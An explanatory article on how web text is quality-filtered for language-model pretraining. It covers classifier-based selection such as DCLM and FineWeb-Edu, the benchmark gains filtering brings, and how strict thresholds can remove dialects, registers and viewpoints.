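# Quality filtering of language-model training data: benchmark gains and the loss of dialects, registers and viewpoints

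## How web text is filtered before a language model is trained

Quality filtering is the step in which developers select the web pages a language model will learn from and discard the rest of those they have collected. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by predicting each token in a corpus from the ones before it. A modern corpus holds trillions of tokens. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, but nearly all the human writing in its training comes from pretraining.

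Training corpora are too large to create, label or review by hand, as Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation. Developers instead select pages using automatic rules and small trained models, both of which are called quality filters.

### Where the text comes from

A few large companies run their own web crawlers, programs that visit web addresses and save what they find. Most other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a small Californian nonprofit of the same name has been building since 2008. The nonprofit publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of the archive in pretraining.

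Common Crawl's staff reject the common description of their archive as a copy of the internet, and it is not a representative sample of the web either. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack interviewed the organisation's director and main crawl engineer about how it picks pages. Since 2017 it has ranked web domains by harmonic centrality. Every other domain adds to a domain's score by one divided by the number of links it takes to get from that other domain to the one being scored, so a domain that links directly adds 1 and a domain two links away adds a half. Domains with high scores are more likely to be included in a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of their pages. Sites that few others link to tend to be left out, and Baack thinks these include many belonging to digitally marginalised communities.

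The crawl also has gaps unrelated to links. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages. The crawler runs from the United States, and sites with several language versions often serve it the English one. The crawls also overlap a good deal. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that only 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. Skrenta's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists representativeness of the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture" among Common Crawl's values, and reports work on languages that web datasets often overlook. Still, the collection is already lopsided before any quality filter is applied.

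### Why developers select at all

Most raw web text is poor material for training a language model. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the text Common Crawl extracts from web pages was gibberish, boilerplate such as menus and error messages, or duplicated text, rather than natural language. Some pages are machine-generated spam containing little more than lists of keywords. Repetition is a particular worry because language models often repeat themselves when they generate text, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, suggests that repetitive training data may be part of the cause.

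Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that such text does harm because hardly anyone uses a language model to produce it. They also warn that filtering too hard may leave a developer without enough text to train on, since pretraining usually passes over its corpus only once or a few times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes every filtering decision as a trade of corpus quality against token volume.

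Developers judge a selection of web text by how well models trained on it do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Two common ones are MMLU, which consists of exam questions, and ARC, which covers school science. In a typical procedure, the FineWeb team trained small models that differed only in their data, gave each the same number of tokens, and compared their scores. They trained two models on different random portions of each version of the data to reduce the effect of chance. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, turned this procedure into a public competition, known as DCLM, with a fixed training recipe and 53 test tasks. They also found that human judgements of a page's quality were of only limited use in picking good training data. In this field, "high quality" has therefore come to mean something close to "raises benchmark scores", which differs from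 its ordinary meaning.

### The filters in order

Pipelines differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026), which presents a new one, describes the core design of those for Common Crawl as largely the same. Filtering tends to begin with the page's address. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe RefinedWeb, an English corpus taken entirely from Common Crawl. To exclude fraudulent and adult sites, they used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. They noticed that commonly used blocklists also caught popular blogging platforms. After this check, software extracts the main text from the page's code and leaves out as much as it can of the menus, headers and advertisements.

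Language identification comes next. A small classifier estimates which language a page is in, and the developer sets a minimum score. The RefinedWeb team used the classifier from *CCNet*, a pipeline that Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built at Facebook. The classifier works on short sequences of characters and was trained on Wikipedia text in 176 languages. The team removed any page whose best-matching language scored below 0.65. Raffel and colleagues used a different tool and required a probability of at least 0.99 that the page was English. Such a strict cut-off could also remove some English pages, since a page with unconventional spelling may well score lower than an encyclopedia article.

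Word blocklists are cruder. The best-known example is from 2019, when Raffel and colleagues built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) and dropped every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Baack notes that this rule also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQ communities.

Heuristic rules look at the shape of the text. C4 again set the pattern:

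- A line stayed only if it ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, and had at least three words.
- A page needed at least five sentences.
- A curly bracket anywhere removed the whole page, because curly brackets are common in program code and rare in prose.

Gopher's developers added their own rules in 2021. They kept a page only if at least 80% of its words contained a letter and it included at least two of eight very common English words, among them "the", "of" and "with". They also removed pages that repeated the same words or phrases too often.

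Some of these rules remove much more text than others. When the FineWeb team tested C4's rules one at a time, the punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, but it also removed around 30% of all tokens. The team instead removed only pages where 12% of lines or fewer ended in punctuation, which removed about 10% of tokens. They chose the 12% threshold by comparing statistics for a better and a worse batch of web text, and kept the rule because benchmark scores rose.

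Developers also remove duplicates, either before or after applying the heuristic rules. Deduplication accounts for a large share of the text removed, but it does not select pages by how they are written.

The remaining filters compare a page with writing that the developer already considers good. A perplexity filter does this with a small language model trained on such writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

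perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in fifty would have a perplexity of 50 on that text; with perfect prediction the figure would be 1. Wenzek and colleagues brought the method to Common Crawl in 2019 in order to select pages close to Wikipedia. A page scores well if its next words are the ones that a model of Wikipedia would expect, so the filter measures resemblance, and truth or usefulness only so far as they go along with resemblance.

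Quality classifiers, the last kind of filter, grew out of a simpler method that selected pages by their Reddit links. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues rejected Common Crawl as training data for GPT-2 because much of it was unintelligible. They instead collected pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's measure of other users' approval. The 45 million links yielded a little over 8 million documents, a corpus called WebText. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), WebText was too small for GPT-3, so OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl, then kept mostly high-scoring pages, plus some low-scoring ones at random. The texts used as good examples are called the reference set, and the score below which a page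 is removed is called the threshold.

The RefinedWeb team used classifiers only to identify languages because they did not want to introduce further biases into the model, a principle they called "neutral filtering". A year later Guilherme Penedo, the first author of the RefinedWeb paper, was also first author of the FineWeb paper, which includes a corpus selected by a classifier for educational value. By 2026 selecting text with classifiers was routine. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline of address blocking, language identification, repetition rules, a classifier for sensitive content and deduplication, and then a quality filter built from fine-tuned language models. The Beam developers require English web pages and science pages to clear a threshold, but do not use a classifier on mathematical pages.

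### How much the filters remove

RefinedWeb filtered web text without a quality classifier. Address blocking and language identification left 48% of the original documents, with language identification responsible for most of the loss. Heuristic rules reduced the share to 23%, and deduplication reduced it to just over 10%.

FineWeb began with 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, deduplication left 20 trillion, and further heuristic rules left the 15 trillion that were released as FineWeb. Its developers then applied the educational classifier and released the result separately as FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents, with no filtering beyond text extraction, and ended with 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6%. Their last step was a classifier that kept the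 top-scoring 10% of the remaining documents.

These percentages describe different kinds of loss. Much of the fall from 240 trillion to 3.8 trillion consists of foreign-language pages, spam and duplicates, which few people would miss from an English corpus. The fall from 15 trillion to 1.3 trillion came after every page in FineWeb had already passed tests for language, repetition and layout. Some rubbish no doubt got through those tests, but a filter that removes nine tenths of the remaining text must be removing a great deal of ordinary, readable English. Most of the argument about quality filtering concerns this last cut.

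### Dialect, register and viewpoint

Readable English varies in dialect, register and viewpoint, and a filter could reduce variety in one without affecting the others. A dialect is a variety of a language, with its own grammatical rules, used by a community or region. One example is African American Language (AAL), which many African Americans use. A register is a way of writing tied to a situation, such as a news report, a diary or a chat message, and the same person may use several. A viewpoint is an opinion or perspective that a text expresses, and it can be expressed in any dialect or register.

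Suppose two newspapers print editorials, one for and one against a limit on rents, both in standard English with full sentences and ordinary punctuation. C4's punctuation rule would keep both, and a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia would probably give them similar scores. If a tenant made the first editorial's argument in a chat thread, in short lines without full stops, the punctuation rule would delete every line. The corpus would lose an example of a register, and perhaps of a dialect, but the opinion would survive in the editorial. A blocklist of one political movement's websites, by contrast, would remove a viewpoint and leave the mix of dialects almost unchanged. Gopher's common-word rule should have little effect on dialects or viewpoints, since all but the shortest pages in almost any dialect of English will contain two of the eight words.

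A filter can also make an opinion rarer in the corpus without referring to it, by discarding the registers that people who hold the opinion mostly write in. Evidence that a filter removes a dialect does not show how often this happens, which has to be measured separately.

Many developers treat choosing a quality filter as an engineering decision that benchmark scores can settle. Critics reply that any working definition of quality favours some people's writing over others', and that adopting one is a social choice whether or not the developer intends it.

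## How a quality classifier scores a page

The score a quality classifier gives a page depends on the examples it was trained on. For DCLM, one of the two classifier-filtered English corpora introduced above, the developers collected texts they considered good and trained a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the other corpus, the developers asked a large language model to grade a sample of pages, then trained a classifier to predict the grades.

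### DCLM's word-pair classifier

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had already passed heuristic rules like RefinedWeb's. The other half, the reference set, combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers made for training AI assistants, with high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things.

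Li and colleagues chose instructions and explanations as their reference set because the resulting model's average benchmark score was 3.5 percentage points higher than with any of the more conventional sets they tried, including a mix like GPT-3's. They also used benchmark scores to choose the threshold, and keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

The classifier runs on fastText, a simple and very fast program for sorting texts into categories. In training, fastText learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages these lists across the page and turns the average into a probability that the page belongs with the reference set. Phrases typical of instructions and explanations therefore raise a page's score, while phrases typical of the rest of the web lower it. The program ignores word order beyond neighbouring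 pairs and cannot check whether a statement is true. Although the method is crude, it beat six alternatives, including a perplexity filter and a method that uses a language model to judge whether each page is helpful.

### FineWeb-Edu's grades

Penedo and colleagues used grades from a large language model instead of collecting a reference set. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from one Common Crawl snapshot for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. Under the instructions, a page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements surround it. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from the school curriculum. For the fourth, the page should be something like a textbook chapter with "a clear and consistent writing style", and for the fifth the style should also be easy to follow. The grade therefore depends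 by design on style as well as subject matter. The team set the level at primary and middle school so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

Grading all of FineWeb with such a large model would have been far too expensive, so the team trained a small model to imitate it. They first converted each graded page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. They then fitted a linear regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. They used 410,000 of the graded pages to find the weights and held back 50,000 as a check. Scoring the whole corpus still took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

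The regression outputs a decimal, which the team rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, so a page needs at least 2.5 before rounding. They chose this threshold because it gave the best balance between benchmarks that test knowledge and others such as HellaSwag. On the held-back pages, the classifier's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines the share of pages passed by the classifier that Llama also passed with the share of Llama's passes that the classifier found. The check treats Llama's grades as correct, so the score measures how well the small model copies the large one, not whether a teacher would agree with either.

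### What the score means

For a classifier like DCLM's, which separates a reference set from ordinary web pages, some simple probability shows what the score measures. The derivation comes from Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first released in October 2025 and revised in June 2026. Write *p*_HQ(*x*) for how common pages like *x* are in the reference set, and *p*_LQ(*x*) for how common they are in the web corpus. (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality.) The classifier trains on equal numbers of both. If it is as accurate as any classifier could be, its score is the probability that a page drawn from this half-and-half mixture came from the reference set:

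*s*(*x*) = *p*_HQ(*x*) / (*p*_HQ(*x*) + *p*_LQ(*x*)).

Dividing the top and bottom by *p*_LQ(*x*) turns this into

*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) / (*r*(*x*) + 1), where *r*(*x*) = *p*_HQ(*x*) / *p*_LQ(*x*).

The score rises with *r*, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by *r*, a likelihood ratio. A page scores well if its kind is more common in the reference set than on the web, so a kind that is common in the reference set can still score poorly if it is even more common on the web.

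Suppose, for example, that recipes make up 4% of the reference set and 8% of the web corpus, while explanations of how vaccines work make up 0.2% of the reference set and 0.02% of the web corpus. Recipes have a ratio of 0.5 and a score of 0.33, and the vaccine explanations have a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. The filter ranks recipes far lower, even though they are twenty times as common in the reference set, because they make up an even larger share of the web corpus.

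An ideal classifier would give a score near zero to any kind of writing missing from the reference set, whatever the reason it is missing. If the people who assembled the set never thought about a dialect, pages in it would rank at the bottom along with the spam. Real classifiers are less exact because they work from word pairs or embeddings, and can score an unfamiliar page higher for features it shares with familiar ones.

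The formula does not apply to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which estimates the average grade that Llama would give to pages with a similar embedding. A kind of page therefore does not score lower for being common.

### Why filtered text can drift from the reference set

Developers often explain classifiers like DCLM's by saying that they would prefer to train on the reference set itself, but it is too small, so they look for web pages that resemble it. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it is at best half right.

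They filtered web text with five different reference sets, keeping progressively smaller shares, and trained very small models on the results, each with 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers). As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science benchmark, generally rose. They also measured how well each model predicted the reference set. If stricter filtering brought the corpus closer to the reference set, these predictions should have kept improving. With every reference set except ARC-Easy's own questions, they improved at first and then got worse. For two of the sets, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

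A standard result in information theory connects these predictions to distance. If a model has learned its training corpus perfectly, its average loss (its prediction error) on the reference set is

*H*(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered),

where *H* is a constant and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the filtered corpus is from the reference set. A rising loss then means a growing distance. No real model learns its corpus perfectly, and small ones least of all, so this is an approximation.

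The paper's explanation for the drift is that the classifier filters the reference set too, in effect. The filtered corpus consists of the web pages whose ratio *r* is above some cut-off τ. Since *p*_LQ equals *p*_HQ divided by *r*, the mix of pages in it is

*p*_filtered(*x*) ∝ *p*_HQ(*x*) / *r*(*x*) if *r*(*x*) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

This describes a reference set without the texts below the cut-off, which are the ones most like ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues say the method gives more weight to reference texts far from the ordinary web, but in the formula only the cut-off does this. Among the remaining texts, dividing by *r* gives the most weight to those just above the cut-off.

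To check the explanation, they split KnowledgePile, a reference set of knowledge-heavy web text, into ten parts by score. As filtering got stricter, the models predicted the top tenth better and the bottom tenth much worse. The high-scoring parts were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Some extra training on the top tenth raised a larger model's ARC-Easy score, while training on the same amount of text from the whole of KnowledgePile did not. So the benchmark gains seem to come from a part of the reference set that suits the benchmark, and from removing poor web text.

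Importance sampling, another selection method, draws web pages so that the overall mix matches the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, models trained on pages chosen this way predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but did worse on ARC-Easy.

The paper also argues that filtered web text can be better training material than the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on, but the evidence for this is thinner. To get a large enough reference set, the team took the 20% of the web corpus that scored highest against OpenOrca. They then trained a second classifier with those pages as its reference set and kept the top 1% of its ranking. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. But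 the reference set was itself filtered web text, so the result may show only that a strict filter works better than a loose one. A fairer comparison would have included the top 1% from the first classifier.

### Does the score track quality?

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the score measures quality in any sense apart from benchmark results. That takes a definition of quality, and they propose one based on how easily a model learns. They call a clean corpus better conditioned than a dirty one if

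*L*(θ_clean, dirty) ≤ *L*(θ_dirty, dirty),

where *L* is the average loss on the dirty corpus, θ_clean is a model trained on the clean corpus and θ_dirty a model trained on the dirty one. In other words, training on the clean text prepares a model for the dirty text at least as well as training on the dirty text does. With perfect training this could hardly happen, because nothing would beat practice on the kind of text used in the test. Real training is imperfect, and a model may learn more in a limited number of steps from text that is easier to learn from.

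The team first tested the definition on corpora whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of the documents. The definition mostly worked. Models trained on less shuffled text did better even on more shuffled text, except when the training text was wholly unshuffled. The team then sorted web pages by classifier score, with OpenOrca as the reference set, and the pattern no longer held. Pages with middle scores were better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because they were more varied.

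That is a failure on one particular test, which the team ran with a single reference set. A filter could fail it and still be useful, since a developer may want a model that is good at science questions and not care how well it predicts chat threads. The paper concludes that the score is only a way to match training data to benchmarks.

One of its side experiments shows how a classifier can learn to score pages on an irrelevant feature. The texts in OpenOrca are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier trained on them learned to score short pages higher. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the team also used shorter web pages as the negative examples. The team also found that no reference set was best for every benchmark. Using KnowledgePile, for instance, favoured pages that help with knowledge tests such as ARC.

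There is some evidence that classifiers can detect a more general kind of quality. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that quality is a measurable density of information and logical coherence, which a classifier should be able to recognise across languages. They trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French (1 would be an identical order). A model trained on the pages it picked averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for a model trained on the French classifier's picks.

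A classifier trained on Nordic languages is very unlikely to score French pages higher for particular French phrases. But the positive examples in all these languages came from similar sources, such as exam questions and instruction datasets, and Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned shared formatting. Their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

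### The same facts in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested more directly whether classifiers respond to style by changing the style of pages while keeping their facts the same. They tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. All three use an embedding model that accepts at most 512 tokens, so they score a long page based on a few hundred words.

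The researchers took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They instructed it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the Nvidia classifiers' averages rose by slightly more. The increase appeared in all 26 subject areas the researchers checked. About 6% of pages went from failing FineWeb-Edu's threshold to passing it, according to the paper's main results (about 7% according to its abstract).

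The scores of some individual pages changed much more. A cheerful first-person review of a cup of rose and chocolate tea scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which opens with the statement that "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would now get the review into FineWeb-Edu. The score of a blog post containing a haiku about rain rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A description of a classroom exercise on binary code already scored above 4, and its score barely changed.

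Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test rewriting into any other style, such as a friendly email, so part of the increase may come from a language model's general tidying rather than from Wikipedia's style. They also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some errors. Even so, putting an account of how one person made a cup of tea into the third person does not make it more educational. The rewriting changed the register of these pages but kept the content roughly constant, and the scores rose with the change in register. The study did not cover dialect.

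Part of the problem comes from the language model that does the grading. The researchers had master's students grade 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students per page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the model used for FineWeb-Edu. These were the pages whose scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages could well be smaller.

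### How much depends on chance

Training a classifier also involves random choices. Developers usually have more reference texts and far more web pages than the classifier needs, so they sample from both using a random seed, a number that determines which ones the computer draws. Turki and colleagues changed this seed, trained a new classifier, and trained a model with a billion parameters on the pages that classifier selected. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in four languages.

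| Language | No quality filter | Classifier, first seed | Classifier, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| Arabic | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.3% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% |

In French, the second classifier seed removed more than half of the gain from filtering, and in Spanish it increased the gain considerably. In Arabic, changing the seed mattered more than filtering. Turki and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on which examples define the quality boundary. They add that in French the classifier's seed mattered more than the language model's training seed. Changing the training seed lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

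The French evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because nearly all of the drop comes from one benchmark, XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Its French version has only 83 questions, and the drop amounts to five more wrong answers. The Spanish change is more convincing because scores changed on several benchmarks. Still, each figure in the table comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

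If the seed does matter this much, some pages near the threshold are kept or removed by chance. This randomness should not disadvantage the same group of writers every time, but a reference set that omits their way of writing would.

### One threshold, two groups

A strict threshold can remove most of a group's pages even if the group's average score is only slightly lower. In an invented example, a corpus has a million pages, 10,000 of them from a small group of writers. Scores in the group and in the rest of the corpus both follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the group's average is half a standard deviation lower. (The standard deviation measures spread; on a bell curve, about two thirds of scores are within one standard deviation of the average.) With this modest gap, a random page from the group would score higher than a random page from the rest 36% of the time.

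The developer applies one threshold to everything:

| Share of whole corpus kept | Threshold, in standard deviations above the corpus average | Share of group's pages kept | Group's pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 31% | about 3,100 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.7% | about 370 |
| 2% | 2.05 | 0.5% | about 50 |

The rows use the same scores and differ only in the threshold. At the loosest threshold, a page from the group is about 62% as likely to be kept as the average page. At the middle one, which is close to what DCLM and FineWeb-Edu use in their last step, it is 37% as likely. At the strictest, it is 27% as likely, and the group's share falls from 1% of the original corpus to about a quarter of 1% of what is left.

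The reason is that a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step away from the middle. At a score *t* standard deviations above the corpus average, the group's curve is exp(−0.5*t* − 0.125) times as high as the curve for everyone else. This ratio is 0.88 at the average, 0.47 at the 10% threshold and 0.32 at the 2% threshold. Tightening the filter therefore removes pages closer to the average, where the group is better represented, and keeps only those at the far end, where it has few.

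This pattern depends on the assumed shape and spread of the scores. If high scores tailed off exponentially, which is more gradual than a bell curve, the group's chance of survival relative to other pages would be the same at every strict threshold. A difference in spread could even reverse the pattern. Suppose the group's average is still half a standard deviation lower but its scores are a quarter more spread out. It would then keep about 34%, 7.7% and 2% of its pages at the three thresholds, matching everyone else at the strictest. A developer therefore cannot work out from average scores alone how many of a group's pages a strict filter will remove.

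## What filtering gains on benchmarks, and how the gain changes with compute

Developers put up with what a strict threshold removes because models trained on the surviving pages score higher on benchmarks. How much higher depends on which benchmarks they use and how much compute they spend on training. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a common estimate of the total for a training run is

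*C* ≈ 6 × *M* × *N*,

where *M* is the number of parameters in the model and *N* is the number of tokens it reads, counting repeats.

### The 2024 experiments

Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with the corpus it was filtered from by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each, using about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs per model. With filtering, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and the filter raised the model from 8 points above chance to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best open corpus on that benchmark, needed about 300 billion.

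For DCLM, Li and colleagues compared several filters on the same pool. They averaged scores over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text filtered only by RefinedWeb's heuristic rules scored 27.5, and adding the word-pair classifier raised this to 30.2. Selecting pages by how many links lead to them gave 26.1, and a classifier working from embeddings gave 27.2, both worse than the heuristic rules alone. At 7 billion parameters and 280 billion tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter.

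The final DCLM model had 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, previously the best model with public training data, and took 40% less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute of the DCLM model. These scores are low by 2026 standards, but they showed that selecting data could substitute for a good deal of compute. Filtering accounts for only part of the result, since the team also added code and mathematics to the filtered web text and ended training on a mixture that was 30% mathematics.

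Leaked test questions probably do not explain the gain. A filter that favours questions and answers might also favour pages that reprint an exam, but when Li and colleagues deleted matches to MMLU questions from their corpus and trained again, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

### What the gain consists of

An average score doesn't show which benchmarks improved. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a newer filter for FineWeb and reported results for nine benchmarks separately. Their classifier works much like DCLM's, but they first tested each candidate reference text by mixing it into the last stretch of a model's training, and kept the sources that raised the model's scores. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each of three corpora.

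| Benchmark | Subject | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 22.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | common sense | 34.3 | 31.5 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag | continuing a passage | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
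| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| SIQA | social situations | 39.0 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| Winogrande | what a pronoun refers to | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Average | | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

FineWeb-Edu's average is 2.3 points above FineWeb's, and almost all of that comes from the two parts of ARC, because gains and losses on the other seven benchmarks nearly cancel out. Ultra-FineWeb does better on common sense, but two thirds of its gain still comes from ARC. Differences of less than a point could easily be noise, but overall, filtering for educational pages improves a model's scores on school questions and does little for its scores on questions about everyday situations.

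Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, keeping only the pages that several classifiers all approved. The average score rose again, to 46.3, and ARC-Easy rose to 73.5, but HellaSwag fell to 41.4 and PIQA to 71.2. Penedo and colleagues had chosen a compromise threshold for FineWeb-Edu because of the same trade-off. A team that cared more about everyday language could reasonably have chosen a lower one.

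The conflict makes sense given which topics the classifier keeps. Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 pages from each corpus, grouped them by similarity into 100 topics and compared the groups' sizes. Education and teaching took up a much larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, as did history, culture and politics. Business, finance and law took up a smaller share, as did entertainment and film, and travel and property. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the FineWeb model was better at predicting general web pages, Reddit and tweets in African American Language.

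The comparison can also depend on how long training lasts. Wang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but that FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA after 380 billion.

### Selecting pages to match a benchmark

Developers who adjust their filters until benchmark scores rise are already targeting the benchmarks indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, tested a filter that targets them directly. The method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses the practice questions that come with ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. It converts the questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into embeddings, then ranks the pages by their similarity to each question. A page's score is its best rank for any question, so a page that closely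 matches one question scores higher than a page that loosely matches many. The researchers then trained a fastText classifier to identify the top 10% of pages and ran it over the whole corpus.

The BETR study trained over 500 models and measured the gain as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means a model reaches the same accuracy with half the compute. On DCLM's web text, which had already been through RefinedWeb-style filtering, BETR had a multiplier of 1.8 over DCLM's classifier and 4.7 over no further filtering. On Nemotron-CC, a corpus from Nvidia, it had a multiplier of 2.5 over DCLM's classifier and 2.8 over Nvidia's own selection. The gain varied widely between benchmarks. Compared with using all of Nemotron-CC, the multiplier was 10.4 for ARC-Easy and only 1.8 for Winogrande. The study's explanation is that the facts in exam questions are found in particular pages, which a filter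 can select, while the skills Winogrande tests come from ordinary text of every kind.

To see how much targeting certain benchmarks lowers scores elsewhere, the researchers built a second version of BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested each on both groups of benchmarks.

| Filter on DCLM's web text | Average on the ten common benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
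|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

BETR ranked first on the benchmarks used to select its training pages and third on the rest. Selecting pages for a single benchmark produced an even narrower model. In smaller training runs, a model trained on pages chosen for HellaSwag scored 28.7% on MMLU, barely above chance, while one trained on pages chosen for MMLU scored 53.0%.

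In the same experiments, DCLM's classifier raised the average on the ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8 in a fairly large run of about 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Almost all of the improvement came from MMLU, which rose by 8.5 points, and the two parts of ARC, which rose by 3.6 and 3.0. Scores on the other seven changed little, some up and some down.

The filters also ranked different pages highest. DCLM's classifier and the two versions of BETR had only 19% of their top pages in common. DCLM's classifier and the BETR version aimed at the 39 benchmarks shared 32%, yet the resulting models had almost identical averages on both groups. Two quite different selections of the web can therefore give nearly equal scores, and a developer could choose between them on other grounds, such as whose writing each one keeps.

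### The best threshold loosens as compute grows

Stricter filtering does not always help, even on benchmarks. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) imitated GPT-3's filter and varied its strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of pages. Every filtered corpus was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering did not mean less training text. As the filter became stricter, the average score of 1.3-billion-parameter models across 13 tasks rose and then fell. Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working once people optimise for it. A page with a very high score may simply have many of the superficial features the classifier has learned.

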